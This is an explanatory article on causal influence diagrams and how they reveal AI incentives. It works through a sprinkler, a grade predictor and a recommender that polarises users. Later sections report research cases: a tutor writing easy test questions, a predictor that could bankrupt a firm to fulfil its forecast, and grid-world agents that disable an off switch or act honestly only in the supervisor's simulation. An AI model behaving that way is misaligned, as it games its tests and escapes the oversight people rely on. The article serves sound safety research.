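# Why inferring an agent's incentives requires knowing the causal structure of its environment

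## What is an incentive, and what does a causal diagram say about one?

An agent's incentives are the things it has reason to learn, respond to or control in pursuit of its objective. AI safety researchers study them because developers usually know which objective they trained a system on but know much less about how it works inside. Since 2019, a group of researchers around Tom Everitt, of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has developed a method for inferring a system's likely behaviour from its objective without examining how it works inside. The method starts from a causal influence diagram, which shows the agent's decisions, observations and objective, and which things in its environment cause which. The researchers also claim that anyone with less information than such a diagram contains will often be unable to work out the incentives at all.

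### Objective, behaviour, incentive

In this literature, an agent is a goal-directed system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (Everitt, Hammond and colleagues) gives animals, humans and organisations as examples. The words "as if" matter for machines because a trained system may run with frozen parameters and receive no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) still treats such a system as maximising the reward it had in training, on the grounds that this predicts what it does.

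Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the theory with a homeowner, Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. He can see the weather forecast and whether the newspaper came that morning. His objective is green grass, and his behaviour is what he does on a particular day, such as leaving the sprinkler off on Tuesday. His incentives are distinct from both and depend on how his objective relates to his surroundings. He has an incentive to consult the forecast but none to check for the newspaper. If a glass roof covered the lawn, he would want green grass as much as before, but a forecast of rain would no longer matter to him. His behaviour on Tuesday doesn't reveal his incentives either, because a neighbour who never waters would also have left his sprinkler off.

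A reward function (or utility) scores outcomes, and the theory assumes that the agent maximises the expected score. A policy specifies the agent's decision for each observation it may receive, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score. An incentive is a fact about what every optimal policy would use, respond to or gain from controlling in a given environment.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) concede that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as the limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that behaviour also depends on factors other than incentives, including limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the interface between agent and environment.

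### Correlation and intervention

Leave Mr Jones out for a moment and consider only a sprinkler and some grass. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives these probabilities for the four combinations:

| | Grass unhealthy | Grass healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler off | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Sprinkler on | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A joint distribution, like this table, lists the probability of every combination of values. We can use it to answer any question about correlation. For example, if the grass is healthy, the chance that the sprinkler is on is 0.45 out of 0.50, or 90%.

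Now suppose somebody lays healthy turf on the lawn. The chance that the sprinkler is on stays at 50%, because transplanted grass has no effect on plumbing. Turning the sprinkler on by hand does affect the grass, which will then be healthy 90% of the time. The table alone is not enough to work out either answer, because it is equally consistent with sprinklers making grass healthy and with healthy grass switching sprinklers on. Probability theory cannot express the difference. *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example "Mud does not cause rain", where probability theory can record only that mud and rain tend to occur together.

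A structural causal model adds what is missing. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and of independent noise. For the sprinkler S and the healthy grass H, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the equations could be:

- S = the result of a fair coin toss
- H = S, except that noise flips the value one time in ten

These equations reproduce the table, and so do the reversed equations, in which H is the coin toss and S copies H with the same one-in-ten error. The two models differ in how they behave under an intervention. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone, so X no longer depends on its usual causes, but its effects still depend on X. Under do(S = 1), the original equations give healthy grass with probability 0.9, while the reversed equations give 0.5 because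 the sprinkler doesn't affect the grass in that model.

This is also what "cause" means throughout the theory. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in this. The sprinkler today influences the grass tomorrow because intervening to turn it on would change the grass. A causal graph shows the same information with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation it enters.

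### Drawing the lawn

A causal influence diagram for Mr Jones starts with chance nodes for the things he does not decide, which are the weather, the forecast and the newspaper. An arrow runs from the weather to the forecast because the weather influences the forecast. The forecast comes out before the rain falls, but it describes a state of the atmosphere that already exists. The newspaper depends on neither, and no arrow connects it to them.

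The sprinkler is a decision node because Mr Jones sets it, and researchers draw it as a rectangle. Unlike other arrows, arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent can observe before it decides. The forecast and the newspaper each have a link to the sprinkler, but the weather does not, because Mr Jones cannot see the coming weather directly. An information link shows only that the observation is available, and a sensible policy may ignore it.

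Last comes what he cares about, the greenness of the grass. This is a utility node, drawn as a diamond, and both the weather and the sprinkler have arrows into it. The finished diagram has five arrows:

| Arrow | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weather → forecast | causal | a change in the weather would change the forecast |
| Weather → grass | causal | rain and sun affect the lawn |
| Sprinkler → grass | causal | watering affects the lawn |
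| Forecast → sprinkler | information link | Mr Jones sees the forecast before deciding |
| Newspaper → sprinkler | information link | he sees whether the newspaper came |

The missing arrows are as informative as the ones drawn. There is no arrow from sprinkler to weather, so watering cannot cause rain, and there is none from newspaper to grass, so the newspaper can affect the grass only through Mr Jones's decision. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give a test for whether a diagram is right: a chain of arrows should lead from one node to another exactly when an outside intervention on the first could affect the second.

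Decision analysts used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict what a system that optimises an objective will do, and for this the diagrams must be causal. Carey explains that an ordinary influence diagram shows the effects of a decision, but the arrows among its other variables need only match the correlations. In a causal influence diagram, every arrow except the information links represents a causal relationship. Researchers still use these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states its problem in them, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists deception, manipulation and reward tampering among the topics that researchers have studied with them and related models.

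### Equations behind the arrows

The diagram so far shows that weather affects grass, but not how much or in which direction. A structural causal influence model adds this information. It consists of a causal influence diagram, an equation for every node except the decision, and a probability distribution for the noise in those equations. The decision has no equation because the agent's task is to choose one, which is called a policy. Once the agent picks a policy, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can compute probabilities and carry out interventions.

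Suppose that half of all days are dry and that the forecast is right eight times in ten, whatever the weather. The newspaper arrives on nine mornings in ten, again whatever the weather. The grass ends up green, worth 1, if Mr Jones waters on a dry day or holds off on a wet one. Otherwise it is parched or waterlogged and worth 0. He can find himself in four situations (two forecasts, newspaper or no newspaper), and with two possible decisions in each he has sixteen policies to choose from, leaving aside those that involve tossing a coin. Here are some of them:

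| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always water | 0.5 |
| Water if the newspaper came | 0.5 |
| Water if the forecast is dry | 0.8 |
| Water if the forecast is wet | 0.2 |

Of the sixteen possible policies, the best is for Mr Jones to water only when the forecast is dry, whether or not there is a newspaper on the step. This policy uses the forecast and ignores the newspaper, which is what it means in this model for him to have an incentive concerning the forecast but not the newspaper. *Agent Incentives* sorts such facts into four concepts, covering the variables an agent would gain from knowing, those it responds to, those it would gain from controlling, and those it can use its decision to control.

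Interventions work as before. If a prankster makes the forecast read "dry" every day, the weather is unaffected, Mr Jones follows his existing policy and waters daily, and his expected utility drops to 0.5. This assumes he does not know about the prank. If someone had warned him before he chose a policy, he could have chosen a different one, so Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions that the agent can adapt to from those it cannot.

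The model uses equations because some questions about incentives are counterfactual. They concern what would have happened on the same occasion had one thing been different. A list of probabilities for each node would have been enough to arrive at 0.8, but probabilities may leave counterfactual questions open, as Carey shows with two models of the sprinkler and the grass. In a version with round numbers, nine in ten patches on the first lawn thrive only when watered, and the tenth thrives only when left dry. On the second lawn, eight in ten thrive only when watered, one thrives regardless and one dies regardless. On either lawn, 90% of the grass is healthy with the sprinkler on and 10% with it off. But on the first lawn, none of the healthy watered patches would have been healthy without the water, while on the second, one in nine would have been. Everitt and colleagues define the two new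 incentive concepts in *Agent Incentives* on the equations because both concepts rest on comparisons of this sort.

### What a reward function leaves out

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, lists four things that a causal influence diagram specifies: the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in the environment, and the limits on the agent's information. A reward function specifies the objectives.

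Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward, already separates the reward from the rest of the environment. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, has a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function, which gives the reward for arriving in a state. In the diagrams of Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, the arrows from state and action to the next state represent the transition function, and the arrow from state to reward represents the reward function. Someone who has only the reward function knows which states are good but not how to reach them.

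Mr Jones's reward function assigns 1 to green grass and 0 to brown. It does not specify how the sprinkler or the weather affects the grass, that the forecast tracks the weather while the newspaper does not, or what he observes before he decides.

The boundary between the reward function and the rest of the causal model depends on how the modeller defines the reward. The modeller could write it as a score for combinations of weather and watering, which would make the two arrows into the grass part of the reward function. Inferring the agent's incentives would still require the causal facts those arrows represent, and the reward function would still leave out the forecast, the newspaper and the information links.

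### The claim, and three ways to read it

The 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues began this line of work with the idea that a goal and an environment together "induce secondary objectives, incentives". It shows how to find possible incentives by inspecting a causal graph. It lists the need to know the graph first as a limitation, but does not argue that knowing less would be insufficient. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise describes the approach as working out what an agent has an incentive to do from a given causal graph.

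Everitt and colleagues make the stronger claim in their 2021 progress report. They write that others have shown causal knowledge to be necessary for inferring incentives, and that it is therefore "often impossible to infer incentives with less information" than a causal influence diagram expresses. They seem to be relying on a theorem about designing incentives in Miller, Milli and Hardt's *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), which a later article by Everitt, Fox and colleagues cites in support of the claim. That article is inconsistent about how many incentives the claim covers. The introduction says that "some incentives" can only be inferred from a causal model, while the conclusion says "most types" and the article lists finding out which ones as future work.

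"Less information" is slippery as well. A diagram contains no probabilities, so a complete joint distribution holds a great deal that the diagram lacks, and the two do not lie on a single scale from less to more. The claim becomes testable once one specifies what the person doing the inferring has instead of the causal structure. Three versions are worth separating. Incentives cannot in general be inferred from:

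1. the reward function alone;
2. the reward function and the joint distribution of the variables, as observed while the agent follows some one policy;
3. the reward function and the distribution of outcomes that each possible policy would produce.

Here, "in general" means "in every environment". One pair of environments is enough to prove a version of the claim if the two agree on everything in the list but differ in at least one incentive, though this does not show how common such pairs are. Refuting that version requires a method that gets the incentives right in every environment from the listed information alone.

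Each version is stronger than the one before, because under it even more information is not enough to infer an agent's incentives. A pair of environments that proves version 3 therefore also proves the other two. Version 3 is the surprising one, because someone who knows the outcomes of every policy, and how the reward function scores them, can calculate each policy's expected utility and pick out the best. That person can predict what an optimal agent will do in this environment but, if version 3 is true, may still be unable to say what the agent's incentives are.

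## How are incentives read from a causal diagram?

An analyst can use a causal influence diagram to rule out many incentives without knowing any probabilities. Everitt and colleagues prove, for each of the four incentive concepts in *Agent Incentives*, which arrows a diagram must contain for the incentive to be possible. The definitions cover an agent that makes one decision, so applying them to several decisions or several agents requires extra care.

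### Four definitions

Write D for the decision, U for the utility, X for the variable in question and E[U | π] for the expected utility of policy π. X has value of information if

max E[U | π] with an information link X → D  >  max E[U | π] without that link,

where each maximum runs over all policies open to the agent and its other observations stay the same. In plain words, the agent could do better if it saw X before deciding. Mr Jones scores 0.8 at best with the forecast and 0.5 without it, so the forecast is worth 0.3 to him. The weather itself also has value of information, although he cannot see it. If he could, he would water on exactly the dry days and score 1, which is 0.2 more than the forecast gets him. The newspaper is worth nothing. The definition leaves out everything downstream of the decision, such as the grass, because he cannot base a decision on its own effects.

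A response incentive concerns what can change the decision once the agent has settled on a policy. From then on, the noise determines everything in the model. Let D(ε) be the decision on an occasion when the noise takes the values ε, and let D_x(ε) be the decision on the same occasion under do(X = x). The policy responds to X if

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and some ε,

and X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In plain words, no policy is optimal unless some change to X would change the decision. Mr Jones has a response incentive for the forecast. He has one for the weather too, because on most days a switch from wet to dry weather would have switched the forecast and therefore his decision. The newspaper has none, since his best policy ignores it.

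X has value of control if

max over π and g of E[U_g | π]  >  max over π of E[U | π],

where g is a new equation for X with the same inputs as the old one, and U_g is the utility after g has replaced it. In plain words, the agent could do better if it also chose how X behaves. Control of the weather would be worth 0.2 to Mr Jones, who could make every day wet and leave the sprinkler off. Control of the forecast would be worth just as much, because he could make it match the weather exactly. Replacing an equation like this is a soft intervention, whereas do(X = x) fixes X at a constant. If constants were the only option, control of the forecast would be useless to him, since a forecast stuck on "dry" contains no information.

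Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather but has no means of doing so. An instrumental control incentive requires both the gain and the means, and its definition uses a nested counterfactual, which takes two steps to compute. Start by working out X_d, the value X would have taken on this occasion if the decision had been d. Then return to the actual decision, set X to that value and compute the utility. The result, written U_{X_d}, is the utility if only X had reacted to the different decision. X has an instrumental control incentive, given what the agent has observed, if for every optimal policy π

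E[U_{X_d} | π, observations] ≠ E[U | π, observations] for some decision d.

The formula means that the decision affects utility through X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the decision, one that influences the environment only through X and one that influences it in all other ways. If the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility, X has the incentive.

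On a day with a dry forecast, Mr Jones waters and can expect 0.8. If the grass had reacted as though the sprinkler were off, he could expect 0.2, so the grass has an instrumental control incentive. The weather would have been the same whatever he did, so it has none. These are the results for the whole lawn:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
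|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | no |
| Forecast | 0.3 | yes | 0.2 | no |
| Newspaper | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| Grass | not applicable | no | 0.2 | yes |

Value of information is the only one of the four concepts whose definition doesn't involve intervening on X. It adds or removes an observation instead, and Carey notes that the results about it hold even for influence diagrams whose arrows are not all causal. The other three definitions each compare the model with what happens after an intervention on X, so they depend on what X causes.

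### D-separation and the minimal reduction

To replace these calculations with a look at the arrows, we need to know when one variable can carry information about another. The standard test is d-separation. Take two variables and a set Z of variables whose values we know, and trace every path between the two, ignoring which way the arrows point. Each node along the way is open or closed to information, depending on how the arrows meet there:

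- In a chain, A → B → C, the node B is open unless it belongs to Z.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the same rule holds. The forecast is informative about the grass because both depend on the weather, but it would add nothing for somebody who already knew the weather.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the node B is closed unless B itself, or something downstream of it, belongs to Z.

Colliders are the least intuitive of these. Suppose the sprinkler ran on a random timer. We would then learn nothing about the weather from finding it on. But if it was on and the grass is green, the day must have been dry, because watering on a wet day would have waterlogged the lawn. The sprinkler and the weather, which were unrelated, become related once we know the state of the grass.

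A path is open if every node along it is open. If no path between two variables is open, Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph. If any path is open, they are dependent given Z in almost all such models.

An observation is requisite if an open path connects it to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. The forecast is requisite because the path forecast ← weather → grass is open, since Mr Jones does not observe the weather. The newspaper's only arrow leads to the sprinkler, so every path from the newspaper to the grass goes through the sprinkler. Conditioning on the sprinkler setting, which is the decision, closes the path newspaper → sprinkler → grass. The other path is newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass. The sprinkler is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it does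 not close the path, but conditioning on the forecast does. The newspaper is non-requisite because both paths are closed.

Deleting the information links from all non-requisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the graph. In the lawn example, this removes only the arrow from the newspaper to the sprinkler. The agent can still do equally well, because it always has an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations.

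### The four criteria

Theorems 9, 12, 16 and 18 of *Agent Incentives* give a graphical criterion for each concept. A directed path follows the arrows.

| Concept | A single-decision graph admits it for X exactly when |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X is a requisite observation after adding the arrow X → D |
| Response incentive | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node |
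| Instrumental control incentive | the original graph has a directed path from D to a utility node that passes through X or ends at X |

A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. The criteria are sound, which means that when a criterion rules out an incentive, no model with that graph has it. They are also complete, which means that they rule out every incentive the graph does not admit, so no other sound test that uses only the graph could rule out more.

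So a negative result is much stronger than a positive one. If the arrows are right, a graph that does not admit an incentive rules it out for all equations and probabilities, whereas an incentive that the graph admits may still be absent from a particular model. For example, Mr Jones might live in a town where nine days in ten are dry and the forecast is still right eight times in ten. Even after a wet forecast, the chance of a dry day there is 69%, so he should water every day, which scores 0.9. The diagram is unchanged and still admits value of information and a response incentive for the forecast, but neither is present in this town.

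According to Carey, nobody has yet established how often incentives are present when the graph admits them. He suggests using an argument like the one that shows open paths almost always produce dependence. For value of information, at least, the answer cannot be "almost always" across all graphs and probabilities, because in the drier town the forecast is worthless for any share of dry days above 80%.

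### Why the criteria hold

The criterion for instrumental control incentives has the shortest proof. To prove soundness, suppose that no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. Then either D has no directed path to X, or X has no directed path to a utility node, because joining two such paths would form a path from D through X to a utility node.

If D has no directed path to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, so X_d equals X and setting X to X_d has no effect. If X has no directed path to a utility node, setting X to any value leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases, U_{X_d} equals U for every value of the noise, so their expectations are equal and X has no instrumental control incentive.

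To prove completeness, suppose a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. We can construct a model with this graph that has the incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later variable on the path copy the one before it, and fix every other variable at 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If the decision had been 0, X would have been 0. Setting X to 0 while keeping the decision at 1 makes every later variable on the path 0, so the utility is 0 instead of 1.

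Completeness is harder to show for the concepts that involve information. An open path from an observation to the utility makes the two dependent in some model, but dependence does not guarantee a better decision, as the drier town example shows. The proof must therefore construct a model in which the agent needs the information.

A simple example of a response incentive has a hidden variable Z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent observes W = X × Z, where X is normally 1, and chooses a decision D of −1, 0 or +1. Its utility is D × Z. Copying W gives the maximum utility of 1 every time, so every optimal policy makes D equal to Z. Under do(X = 0), W is 0 whatever Z is, so D can no longer match Z every time and must sometimes differ from the original decision. The full proof extends this idea to graphs with many intermediate variables and crossing paths.

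Analysts had long known that the value of information criterion was sound. Carey believes he and his co-authors were the first to correctly prove that it is also complete in the single-decision case.

### The grade predictor

One of the two main examples in Carey is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of the prediction. In this hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The diagram has seven arrows:

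- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- predicted grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade and gender → predicted grade, both information links

The incentives are easier to check with some invented numbers. Half the students belong to group 1 and half to group 0. Eight in ten students from group 1 attend school 1, and eight in ten from group 0 attend school 0. Nine in ten students at school 1 pass, and nine in ten at school 0 fail. The predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

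High school is requisite because an open path runs from it through education and grade to accuracy. The best policy is to predict a pass for everyone from school 1 and a fail for everyone from school 0, which is right 90% of the time. Without observing the school, the predictor would be right at most 50% of the time, so observing it adds 0.4 to expected accuracy. High school also has a response incentive because its information link remains in the minimal reduction.

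Gender is non-requisite because its only arrow leads to the predicted grade, and the only path from there to the actual grade goes back through high school, which the predictor observes. The minimal reduction therefore removes the link from gender, leaving no directed path from gender to any other variable. The graph admits none of the four incentives for gender.

The predictor does not observe race, but the minimal reduction contains the directed path race → high school → predicted grade, so the graph admits a response incentive for race. This example has such an incentive, because the predictor is optimal only if its predictions respond to race. For instance, the model predicts that a student from group 1 at school 1 will pass. If she had belonged to group 0, with the noise unchanged, she would have attended school 0 and the model would have predicted a fail. Race has no value of information,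 however. Adding it to the inputs would not improve the predictions, because the school already accounts for everything that race could reveal about the grade.

Education and grade show the reverse pattern. The graph admits value of information for both, but neither has a response incentive because neither has a directed path to the prediction. Knowing the actual grade in advance would raise accuracy from 0.9 to 1. The graph also admits value of control for race, high school, education and grade. For example, a predictor that could make every student pass would never be wrong. But the predictor cannot influence any of these four variables, because the only directed path from its decision is the arrow to accuracy. Accuracy is therefore the only variable with an instrumental control incentive.

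This matters for fairness because of a definition by Kusner and colleagues, called counterfactual fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

P(D_{a′} = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, all observations o and all pairs of values a and a′ of the attribute, as long as o and a can occur together. In plain words, changing somebody's race or gender would not change the probability of any decision about them. The student from group 1 shows that the best predictor fails this test for race: her chance of a predicted pass would drop from 100% to 0%.

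Carey proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Under an older criterion from Kusner and colleagues, the mere possibility of unfairness requires only a directed path from the attribute to the decision in the original graph. Race and gender both have such a path, so a badly trained predictor could discriminate by gender, but only race gives an optimal predictor an incentive to discriminate.

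Carey's remedy is to drop high school from the predictor's inputs. This removes the response incentive for race, but accuracy in the numerical example falls to 50%. Race also gains value of information, because the input that made it redundant is gone. Adding race would raise accuracy to 74%, so the designers would have to keep race out as well.

### The content recommender

The other main example is an algorithm that chooses posts to show a user and is rewarded by the number of clicks. Its designers want it to suit the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions in order to get more clicks. In *Agent Incentives*, the algorithm observes a model of the user's original opinions. The diagram has these arrows:

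- original opinions → model of opinions → posts, where the second arrow is an information link
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

Only influenced opinions and clicks lie on a directed path from the posts to the clicks, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive for these two variables. The posts cannot affect the original opinions or the model of those opinions, so the graph does not admit this incentive for either. The algorithm might still gain if a user had held different opinions from the start, so the graph admits value of control for both. It also admits value of information and a response incentive for both, because these two variables help the algorithm choose posts that the user will click on.

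To calculate the incentive on influenced opinions, suppose that every user starts out moderate. Calm posts leave users moderate, and polarising posts turn them extreme. The number of clicks depends on the posts and on the user's resulting opinions:

| | Moderate user | Extreme user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 7 | 2 |
| Polarising posts | 6 | 10 |

The algorithm gets 7 clicks from calm posts and 10 from polarising ones, so it shows polarising posts. The nested counterfactual keeps the polarising posts but gives the user the opinions that calm posts would have produced, which results in 6 clicks. Since 6 differs from 10, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinions. An ordinary intervention that switched to calm posts would give 7 clicks, but the drop from 10 to 7 combines the posts' effect on opinions with their direct effect on clicks.

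Everitt and colleagues propose to reward the algorithm instead for predicted clicks, with the prediction based on the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. In the new diagram, the utility node is predicted clicks, with arrows from the posts and the model. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so the graph no longer admits an instrumental control incentive or value of control for those opinions.

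In the numerical example, the prediction uses the moderate column, where calm posts get 7 clicks and polarising posts get 6, so the algorithm now shows calm posts. It still responds to the original opinions through the model, but, as with race in the grade predictor, it would gain nothing from seeing them directly. The reward now depends on those opinions only through the model, which the algorithm already observes.

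The predictions must leave out the effect of changing the user's opinions. If the designers trained the click predictor on users whom earlier polarising posts had already made extreme, it might predict 10 clicks for polarising posts, and the algorithm would show them again. One way to avoid this is to train the predictor on users who have each seen only one post.

Carey later replaces predicted clicks with "hypothetical clicks", the clicks the user would give if their opinions had developed as if they had viewed inert posts, which do not change opinions. This reward is itself a nested counterfactual, with inert posts as the alternative decision. Nobody can observe it, because the user has seen the actual posts. Carey cites Carroll and colleagues, who showed that under certain assumptions one can estimate it from gradual shifts in users' behaviour.

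### Later revisions: intent and impact

Carey's thesis extends the definitions from single variables to sets of variables, and lets response incentives involve soft interventions as well as constants. It also compares instrumental control incentives with intent. Under one definition, subtractive intent, the recommender that picks polarising posts over calm ones intends to change opinions if, without their effect on opinions, polarising posts would do no better than calm ones. In the example with real clicks, polarising posts would fall from 10 clicks to 6 without that effect, below the 7 for calm posts, so the intent is present. If the 6 in the table were an 8, the instrumental control incentive would remain, because 8 still differs from 10, but the subtractive intent would disappear, because 8 is more than 7.

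Under an older definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which Carey calls additive intent, however, the recommender does not intend to change the user's opinions. This definition asks whether calm posts would get as many clicks if the user's opinions became extreme anyway, and they would get only 2, compared with 10. Both kinds of intent have the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so the diagram alone cannot distinguish the three concepts, even though they give different answers in particular models.

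A separate concept covers side effects. If the 8 stays in the table and the recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, it will choose polarising posts, because a moderate user would click on them 8 times and on calm posts only 7. Users will become extreme as a result, although the recommender gains nothing from the change and has no instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions.

Carey calls this an impact incentive. Choose a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c above zero. X has an impact incentive relative to that baseline if every optimal policy π satisfies

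E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c,

where X_π is the value X takes under π. In plain words, every optimal policy makes X differ from what it would have been under the baseline. A graph admits an impact incentive for X exactly when both X and a utility node are downstream of the decision, whether or not X lies between them. The definition as printed restricts X to variables that are not downstream of the decision, evidently a slip, since the decision could have no impact on those.

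If the designers want opinions to stay near a baseline, they can subtract a penalty that grows with the distance from it. This adds a directed path to the diagram, from the posts through influenced opinions to the penalty. The diagram again admits an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because the recommender can gain by keeping them near the baseline.

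## Why is the reward function not enough?

To show that the reward function alone doesn't determine an agent's incentives, we need two environments with the same reward function and different incentives. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives a simple example. A pilot has an incentive to move to a safe altitude, but the safe altitude is different for an aeroplane and a helicopter, so two pilots with the same goal have incentives to move to different altitudes.

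### Two schools

Suppose two schools use the same tutoring system, whose reward is the pupil's score on an end-of-term test. In both schools, the system can spend its time either teaching the pupil or writing easy test questions. On the standard test, an untaught pupil scores 50 and a taught pupil scores 70. On an easy test, every pupil scores 90, whether or not they were taught.

In the first school, an exam board sets the test and never sees the system's questions. In the second, the staff use the system's questions whenever it has written some.

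| Decision | Score in the first school | Score in the second school |
|---|---|---|
| Teach | 70 | 70 |
| Write easy questions | 50 | 90 |

The best policy is to teach in the first school and write easy questions in the second. To check for an instrumental control incentive on the test's difficulty, we keep the best decision but set the difficulty to the value it would have had under the other decision. In the second school, an untaught pupil then takes the standard test and the score drops from 90 to 50, so the incentive is present. In the first school, the system's decision doesn't affect the test's difficulty, so the score stays at 70 and there is no such incentive.

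The results for the pupil's knowledge are reversed. In the first school, the score would fall from 70 to 50 if the pupil knew only what an untaught pupil knows, so the system has an incentive to control the pupil's knowledge. In the second school, extra knowledge would make no difference on the easy test, so the system has no incentive to teach. The value of control over the test's difficulty also differs. It is 20 points in the first school and zero in the second, where the system already controls the difficulty.

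In both schools the reward is the score, and the score depends on knowledge and difficulty in the same way. The schools differ only in one arrow, from the system's decision to the difficulty of the test. This proves version 1. If the system always teaches while we watch, the pair also proves version 2, because the records of both schools then show taught pupils, standard tests and scores of 70. The pair can't prove version 3, because the two schools have different outcomes under the policy of writing easy questions.

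*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes a more realistic pair of environments. A system that predicts share prices is rewarded for accuracy. If nobody trades on its predictions, it can earn reward only by forecasting well. If traders do act on them, it can also forecast that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, which may bankrupt the company and make the forecast accurate. The second environment again has an extra arrow, from the prediction to the price.

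### One reward and four learning algorithms

For a system that learns, the training set-up matters as well as the environment, because it determines which consequences of a decision affect what the system learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied this for agents whose actions a supervisor can override. They extended the Markov decision process with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that an agent with policy π ends up performing action a in state s. This function can represent an off switch, a safety filter or a damaged robot arm.

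An agent could avoid overrides that would reduce its reward by steering the environment towards states where overrides constrain it less, for example by disabling its off switch. It could also adopt a policy that looks harmless to the supervisor and so doesn't trigger an override.

Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms. Three of them keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent performs action a in state s. After each step they move this estimate towards

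reward + γ × Q(next state, next action),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithms differ in the "next action" they put into this formula:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, even if the supervisor would have blocked it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, again before any override.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually performed, so the effects of later overrides enter the estimates for earlier actions.
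- Evolution strategies do without such estimates. They try out whole policies and favour the ones with the highest total reward, overrides included.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if there were no overrides, provided training keeps returning to every action in every state. In the influence diagram for these two algorithms, the override function has no arrow to the agent's actions, so the diagram admits no incentive to steer the environment away from overrides or to look harmless. The diagram for evolution strategies has this arrow and admits both incentives. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not the present one, and its diagram admits only the incentive to steer the environment.

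These predictions were tested in two small grid worlds designed by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then become random and it has trouble reaching the goal.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
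|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they treat drunken moves like any other override and learn as if neither had happened. A designer who wants good behaviour in both environments can record the move the agent chose before the whisky changed it. Drunkenness then becomes part of how the environment responds to that choice, so Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

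In a third environment, the agent could earn 2 for completing a task honestly or 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. The supervisor first simulated the agent on a practice version and, if it exploited the flaw there, forced it to abort the real task for a reward of −3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw in both versions, and the supervisor caught them. Empirical Sarsa did only the practice version, where nobody intervened and the flaw was worth 1. Evolution strategies produced an agent that was honest in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 training runs.

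So somebody who knew the reward function, and even the layout of the grid, could not tell whether the agent would disable its off switch. But these results fit the definition of an incentive less neatly than the example of the two schools does. An incentive is a fact about optimal policies, and a Q-learning agent that the supervisor catches every time is following a policy that is optimal only in a simplified environment without the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt therefore draw each diagram to show the causal structure that the algorithm optimises, which may differ from the true one. Even this doesn't work for Empirical Sarsa, because it doesn't correspond to a single well-defined optimisation problem.

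### Cutting the link to the reward function

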